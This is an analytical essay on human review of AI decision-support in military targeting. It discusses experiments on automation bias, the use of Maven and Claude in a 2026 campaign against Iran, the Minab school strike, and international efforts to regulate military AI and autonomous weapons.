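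In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the plane against a guide.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
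|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of the experiment | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in twelve, and members of the public did so more than twice as often.

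The last row may overstate algorithmic aversion, the tendency to distrust good advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. They analysed 516 cadet rounds, roughly the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

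The cadets also took account of testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", but in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. The public barely distinguished between tested advisers and those still being tested. The cadets' response is a good reason to give reviewers a system's test results.

Reviewing intelligence is harder than the cadets' task in this experiment. The cadets could check the picture against a reliable guide, whereas an analyst may have only an old database entry. Analysts also have to catch omissions, but the experiment tested only wrong advice, so it does not show whether the cadets would have noticed that a summary left out four complaints about fuel.

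### Tests with soldiers and analysts

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, came closer to real targeting. The researchers built a close copy of a military decision-support system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Their summary, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations to the display reduced this aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

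This result is hard to reconcile with the 20-second checks one officer described in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. But soldiers might also behave differently in an experiment, where they know researchers are watching and nobody is waiting for the next target.

A reviewer who distrusts a machine can still be wrong. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this. The opposite happened in 2003, when faulty automatic identification by Patriot missile systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice at the time favoured the automatic settings.

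Surveys of trust also don't measure whether officers notice an AI tool's mistakes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. Their answers could help predict whether officers will use a tool.

There is even less evidence about intelligence analysts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in this field. It identifies only one directly relevant test, in which ten expert reviewers judged deliberately deceptive reports on cyber threats to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones. The sample is very small, but the result is plausible because a reviewer who sees only a well-written text has little to check it against.

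Software can quickly produce more options than people can read. In one US Air Force trial, described in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with about the same accuracy as people. At ten seconds per solution, reviewing one company's output would take almost 17 hours, so a commander would have to rely on the software to narrow the list.

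A later trial favoured the machines more clearly. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of their options were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best program's plans were workable. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* quotes an American general as saying that the errors in AI-made plans were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. A reviewer might spot such an error even if their own plan would have been worse, but they would need to know the weather and the sensors.

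### The campaign against Iran

The war began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The opening pace was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kane and Chaudhry report a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, puts the total at 13,500 and writes that Maven supported almost all of them.

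Officials described the software as an aid to human decisions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven had matched targets with units and suggested plans of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Pentagon officials stressed that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, a second-hand account of Bloomberg's reporting.

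These accounts leave it unclear what "generating" a target meant. If the software mostly retrieved sites from an existing list, analysts had probably examined them before the war. If it proposed new sites that morning, that day's review may have been their first.

### How much review would 1,000 targets need?

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each could have received more than 86 seconds of attention because many people can work at once. Reviewing each target for thirty minutes would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Having a second person repeat every review would bring the total to 125 people.

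Those numbers are manageable for a large military if it assigns the people in advance. In the earlier army exercises with Maven, the targeting cell had only about 20 people. If they all did nothing but review for eight hours, they would have less than ten minutes per target. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Project Maven that describes a pace of 5,000 targets in a day. Reviewing each of those for half an hour would take 313 people working eight-hour shifts.

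The number of mistakes left after review depends on both the machine and the reviewer. The table uses invented error rates for a list of 1,000 targets and assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct one.

| Machine's error rate | Wrong targets on the list | Share the reviewer catches | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 10% | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| 2% | 20 | None | 20 |

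A machine that makes far fewer errors may therefore not improve results if its users stop checking its work. This is a realistic danger, because reviewers who have seen 200 good recommendations in a row have little reason to expect a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review that reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy.

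A second reviewer could help a great deal. If each reviewer caught 80 percent of the errors independently, only four of the original 100 would remain. But if both looked at the same out-of-date record, close to 20 would probably remain.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a death toll of at least 168 and writes that over 100 of the dead were under 12.

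The school site closely resembles the invented Building 14. It was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. The school had separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a March report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website and was active on social media.

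News outlets reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found US forces probably responsible for the strike. According to Just Security's summary of those reports, the inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still classified the site as a military target.

Later reports suggest that people had noticed the problem. An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the Los Angeles Times. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for reasons of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*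 (2026) reports that these alerts were built into the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. If so, people overrode a useful warning from the software.

More than 120 days after the strike on the Iranian school, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released its findings, according to an Associated Press report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July. Lawmakers demanded the findings later that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The military had opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a separate intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, later testified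 that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The investigation was still unpublished in late September.

### Was AI to blame for the strike?

The available evidence points to old data and human error as the main causes of the Iran school strike. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Former officers and other unnamed sources told Semafor the same (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The Semafor sources thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the United States had built up over decades.

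Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Public evidence does not show whether Maven displayed or ranked the site, whether Claude summarised any documents about it, or whether the pace of the campaign shortened the final check. Software could have passed an old error into a strike plan without creating it.

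Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can compare satellite images and search public information faster than people. That depends on what someone asks it to do. Image-comparison software might have detected the new wall, but a language model given only the military database would have repeated that the site was a naval facility.

Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for rechecking planned targets. But Maven still can't correct the military's official databases, so its warnings help only if someone acts on them.

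There is little public evidence that software and reviewers together harm fewer civilians than reviewers alone. Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of Maven in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. He found that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number and kind of strikes may also have changed.

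### The September hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

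The school strike gives some support to that warning, because people had authority over the target and the error still got through. But no serving commander or Pentagon official was on the witness list, so the hearing was a poor way to learn how many reviewers worked on the campaign or how often they rejected a target.

According to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026), decision-support systems can increase the scale and speed at which forces find and attack lawful targets. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would not address this concern, because each approved strike could be lawful while the total destruction kept growing.

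### The case for quick reviews

The best defence of fast approval is that most of the work can happen before the war. Militaries distinguish "deliberate" targets, which they choose in advance, from those that appear during the fighting. Albergotti's sources say that military lawyers scrutinise deliberate targets long before a strike, and that reviewers look at them again in the final 24 to 48 hours. If staff prepared 1,000 targets over a year of 250 working days, the 500 hours of review would come to two hours a day. The last check could then be short, because it would only have to show whether anything had changed.

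This is a sound way to organise review, and the experiments lend it some support. Cadets with only seconds to decide usually rejected wrong advice when they had a guide to check it against. Software that gathers the relevant images and documents can also give reviewers more time to study them.

But Minab was apparently a deliberate target. A review done years earlier becomes less reliable as a site changes, so early vetting makes the final check more important. Staff would need to compare a recent image with the one earlier reviewers used. Without that comparison, according to Albergotti, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

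The defence is also weakest for the targets where AI is most useful. The same sources say the military uses AI mainly for unknown or moving targets, and nobody can spend years vetting a missile launcher that arrived that morning. A quick decision may still save lives if the launcher is about to fire.

### What effective review needs

The first requirement is time, though the experiments support this only indirectly. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which combined time pressure with more obscured pictures. The study therefore can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Reports that officials skipped checks at Minab for "expediency" are more direct evidence, but they come from unnamed sources. More time also wouldn't have helped if reviewers had spent it studying a photograph taken before the wall was built.

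There is stronger support for checking targets against independent evidence. A current satellite image or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, but rechecking the target database could not. The law also supports such checks. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* explains that attackers must take precautions to verify that a target is military, a legal duty set out most prominently in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I.

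An on-screen explanation is a weaker check than a second source of information. It can help a reviewer find the doubtful source behind a recommendation, but it adds no new evidence. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations made soldiers less averse to AI, which is an improvement only when the AI deserves more trust.

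Training probably helps, but the West Point study does not prove it, because the cadets were better at the task from the start and people who choose a military academy differ from other students. The cadets still made fewer errors after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. Background in AI made no clear difference by itself, so general military training might matter more than lessons about AI.

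A short course could make matters worse if it gave people confidence without much understanding, as the pattern in the nine-country study suggests. The Army could check whether its eight-hour Maven course does this by testing soldiers before and after it. Warnings alone are unlikely to be enough. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) repeatedly told marketing and sales professionals that an AI often made mistakes and asked them to find the errors in its data analysis. Breaking the analysis into clear steps and showing alternatives helped, but participants still often struggled to reason through it.

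Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a target, or at least to stop the process until someone has checked it. None of the experiments tested this under realistic conditions, because no participant had a commander waiting for an answer. If the CNN account of Minab is right, doubts reached officials who could have acted on them, but no rule required them to act. A stronger system would block a strike on a planned target if the intelligence was old, until a named officer had confirmed the site or accepted the risk in writing. Kahn and colleagues add that individual judgment offers little protection if staff follow standard procedures that rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Hudson argues that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike causes grave civilian harm, and he wants one.

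Finally, disagreements need to leave a record that later reviewers will see. The analyst's 2019 note, for example, should have appeared beside the target in every system that listed it, and stayed there until someone resolved the disagreement. Such records would also show how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations and how often those rejections turn out to be right.

Rejection rates alone can mislead, since a reviewer may reject few targets because the software is good. A military could measure reviewers directly by planting errors in an exercise. If staff added 50 schools, clinics and empty buildings to a list of 1,000 targets and reviewers caught only 15, commanders would know before a war that their human check missed 70 percent of such mistakes.

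## What have states agreed with one another?

States have not agreed on any binding rules specifically for military AI. Many have endorsed political texts that call for human control, testing and auditable data, but governments can ignore these texts without legal consequences. In November 2026 the parties to a UN weapons convention gave a group of experts two more years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The instrument would probably not cover most intelligence software.

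The general law of war still applies whenever forces use AI in an attack. The table lists the main texts states have added to it, none of which is legally binding.

| Text | Does it cover intelligence software? | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | 47 states by November 2023, including the United States but not China, Russia or India |
| Summit texts, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Yes, in general terms | About 60 states at each of the first two summits, 35 at the third |
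| General Assembly resolution 80/58, 2025 | Yes, as part of military AI in general | The UN General Assembly |
| US–Chinese nuclear statement, 2024 | No, only the decision to use nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi |
| Expert report on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Mostly not | The weapons convention's parties, by consensus |

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. By November, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

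The declaration's definition of AI includes software that makes predictions or recommendations and never leaves "the digital realm". It therefore covers Maven and models that draft intelligence reports, which are mostly outside the scope of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

The declaration calls for senior officials to oversee "high-consequence applications". It also says that people who use a system, or approve its use, should understand its limits well enough to make informed judgments and resist automation bias. But it doesn't require anyone to approve each target or check a draft report against its sources.

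A state's own "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit data sources and documentation. An American auditor could then trace the entry for Building 14 back to its 2023 photograph, but an ally who received the coordinates would have no right to do the same.

States should test each system rigorously throughout its life and be able to switch it off if it misbehaves. Each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses". A government that took this literally would have to approve a general-purpose language model separately for each task.

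Endorsing states promise to carry out these measures and to release "appropriate information" about how they do so, but each government decides what is appropriate. The text sets no deadlines or penalties and creates no body to monitor compliance.

The declaration's current standing in Washington is unclear. It has no procedure for leaving, so a government can stop acting on it without announcing it. Some American rules still match it, such as the legal reviews and senior approvals in Directive 3000.09, but others now depart from it. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy lists testing among the "blockers" to eliminate, and the operational test office has taken its public reports offline. Those reports covered weapons of all kinds, but removing them fits poorly with the declaration's promise to publish more.

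### The summits on responsible military AI

A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), also began in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China supported the first summit's Call to Action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action, but China did not.

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its non-binding text, and neither the United States nor China signed. The text called for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. It also encouraged states to share information about their national oversight where security allowed. Given how few countries signed, a binding agreement with the same content was unlikely to follow soon.

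Human Rights Watch credits the declaration and the summits with raising awareness, but objects that their abstract language of "responsibility" could obscure duties that states already have. The objection is a good one for targeting, because Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, which is firmer than a call to act responsibly.

### Resolution 80/58 and the June 2026 exchanges

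The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI and international security on 1 December 2025. Its resolutions are recommendations to states. This one led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

In a briefing for that meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states met several conditions. They would have to keep unreliable data, and data gathered in breach of human rights, out of systems that contribute to the use of force. The systems would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and work at a speed and scale that their users could mentally handle.

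That last condition would affect staffing as well as software. If a headquarters could not show that its reviewers had enough time for each target, it would have to hire more reviewers or attack fewer targets.

Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common good practices for TEVV, legal reviews, audits and post-attack reviews. It argues that existing law makes testing necessary because attackers must verify targets and limit civilian harm, and they cannot do either without knowing how their tools are likely to perform. The argument is persuasive for software that strongly influences the choice of target, though the law does not specify how many tests are enough.

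Some of the group's recommendations on civilian protection are for domestic measures. Each state would explain in its military doctrine how it will keep AI from lowering the standard of protection. People harmed in attacks that involved AI would have an accessible way to seek a remedy.

The moratorium is the proposal least likely to succeed, since it would ban much of what US forces did with Maven in Iran. It would also invite arguments about the word "basis", because an officer could claim to have relied mainly on other evidence. Common testing practices are more realistic, because experts from rival powers have already unofficially agreed on some.

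*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October. The vote is weak evidence of support for rules on targeting software, because a government that wants limits on weapons that choose their own targets may want fewer limits on software that advises its officers.

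### The September report on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore draft rules without deciding whether those rules would become law.

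The group met formally for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. He summarised the report at a preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report calls for enough control and human judgment to comply with the law of armed conflict. It says people must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances, and it contains measures to reduce risk at each stage of the weapon's life. It also covers responsibility. A separate United Nations transcript shows that Peru's delegate had welcomed wording in the draft that accountability cannot pass to machines.

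The chair's summary did not mention data. At consultations in January, some participants had complained that the draft no longer included agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

The group made concessions to reach consensus on its report. Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also finds that the report leaves out some of the group's progress, but describes it as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

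Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, its delegate said that even paragraphs containing "must" only restated duties that each state already had. Turkey also did not read "control and human judgment" as requiring constant direct control of a weapon. If other governments read the report the same way, they could endorse every paragraph without changing their conduct.

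### Which systems does the report cover?

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator.

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that whether a system counts as autonomous under the report depends on what it can do, not on what its designers intended. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 gives more weight to intent. A drone that could fly a whole mission alone, but whose makers intend an operator to pick every target, could therefore be semi-autonomous under the directive and autonomous under the report.

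The two texts are closer on groups of targets. The chair gave the example of a particular formation that the attack's planners have themselves identified. If an operator picks one column of missile launchers and the drone selects which of them to hit, the description probably doesn't cover the drone. It does cover a drone that searches a valley and attacks any launcher it finds.

Intelligence software mostly falls outside the talks between states because they concern weapons. The *Final report* (2025) of the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties records that the group's mandate covered "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". A model that drafts a report on a foreign brigade does not engage a target. Maven can help find a target and match it with a weapon, but as long as an officer selects the target, a person has intervened.

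The boundary is less certain when analysis software feeds a weapon directly. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, while the final report refers to components "operating together". The chair thought the meaning had not changed.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) disagrees, giving the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under the old wording, but the new wording could include looser connections like this. In a network where one sensor finds a target, a program analyses the data and a weapon fires, the program might count as part of an autonomous weapon. States might then have to give it a weapons review under Article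 36. It is unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

That reading could close part of the gap around targeting software, but only where no person approves the target. It would not have applied to the 20-second checks in Gaza that an officer described, because a person formally approved the target.

### The November review conference

The number of states that accepted the group's draft as a basis for negotiating rose from 42 to more than 70 in a year, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

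Løvold reports that before the review conference, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days a year, with a draft by 2028.

The conference accepted the longer timetable but not the commitment to a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate for a binding agreement. The experts will instead "elaborate an international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. By the time of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

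Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Both have a point. Drafting an instrument is a more definite task than formulating elements of one, but any single party can still block making it binding in 2028.

The supporters could also negotiate outside this convention, as states frustrated with it did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A treaty made that way could be stronger, but the United States, Russia and China would probably not join, so it would not bind several of the main developers of autonomous weapons.

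### China's proposals and American objections

China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons for years, but it defines them narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the convention, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" systems, meaning those that are lethal, work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would not cover a drone that can be switched off, so China could accept it and still build the drone that searches a valley by itself.

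The United States objects more broadly to new treaty prohibitions. JURIST reports that it favoured voluntary norms at the review conference. Russia argued that existing law covers the technology. It had told the preparatory meeting in September that each state should decide how to exercise human control. At that meeting, China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which committed it to very little.

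### Pledges on nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither pledge.

The word "informing" makes the 2022 pledge broader than the Lima statement. Suppose a warning system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack, and a president orders a nuclear strike in response. The order would be consistent with the Lima statement because a human made the decision. Under the 2022 pledge, people should also have been involved in producing the warning, where they might have caught the error.

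Neither pledge is a treaty, and the Lima statement does not legally bind Biden's successor. The American framework that required a human in the loop for such actions ended in June 2026, and the Senate committee's proposed ban on letting AI make launch decisions was still a draft in July. The United States and China could strengthen the Lima statement by extending it to warning and intelligence, but neither would find it easy to show the other how its warning systems work.

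### Can anyone check whether states comply?

A common objection to rules on military AI is that nobody can verify compliance. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that lets one of them choose its own targets. Engineers could also change the software after an inspection without the inspector knowing. Turkey also stated for the record that the September report does not require states to share source code or training data, the most obvious things for an inspector to request.

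Wreckage provides some evidence, but even the readable code in the Russian drone could not show whether an operator had chosen the target.

Some measures are easier to check than others.

| Measure | What outsiders could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published policies | Whether a state has rules, and how they change | Whether units obey them |
| Shared test methods | Whether two states measure errors in the same way | Whether the tested version is the one in use |
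| Incident reports | Whether they match wreckage, satellite images and witness accounts | Near misses and secret missions |
| Published numbers of reviewers | Roughly how long each target could have received, given the number of strikes | How carefully reviewers looked |
| Attack logs | Who approved a target and when, if the state hands the logs over | Records that the state altered or left out |

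Publishing reviewer numbers would take little effort and reveal no source code. If the numbers worked out to only a few minutes per target, the military could reply that it had vetted most targets earlier, and an investigator could then ask for the dates of that vetting.

Rules that are hard to verify can still matter. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. Signing a treaty doesn't guarantee compliance, but the convention gave other governments clear grounds to object once they learned of the Soviet programme. Much of the law of war works similarly, since investigators usually examine an attack after it has happened.

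Incident reports are probably the most useful of these measures, because outsiders can compare them with physical evidence. After the Minab strike, analysts could trace the school's history from old satellite images without access to any military software. But they could not tell from the images who had last reviewed the target.
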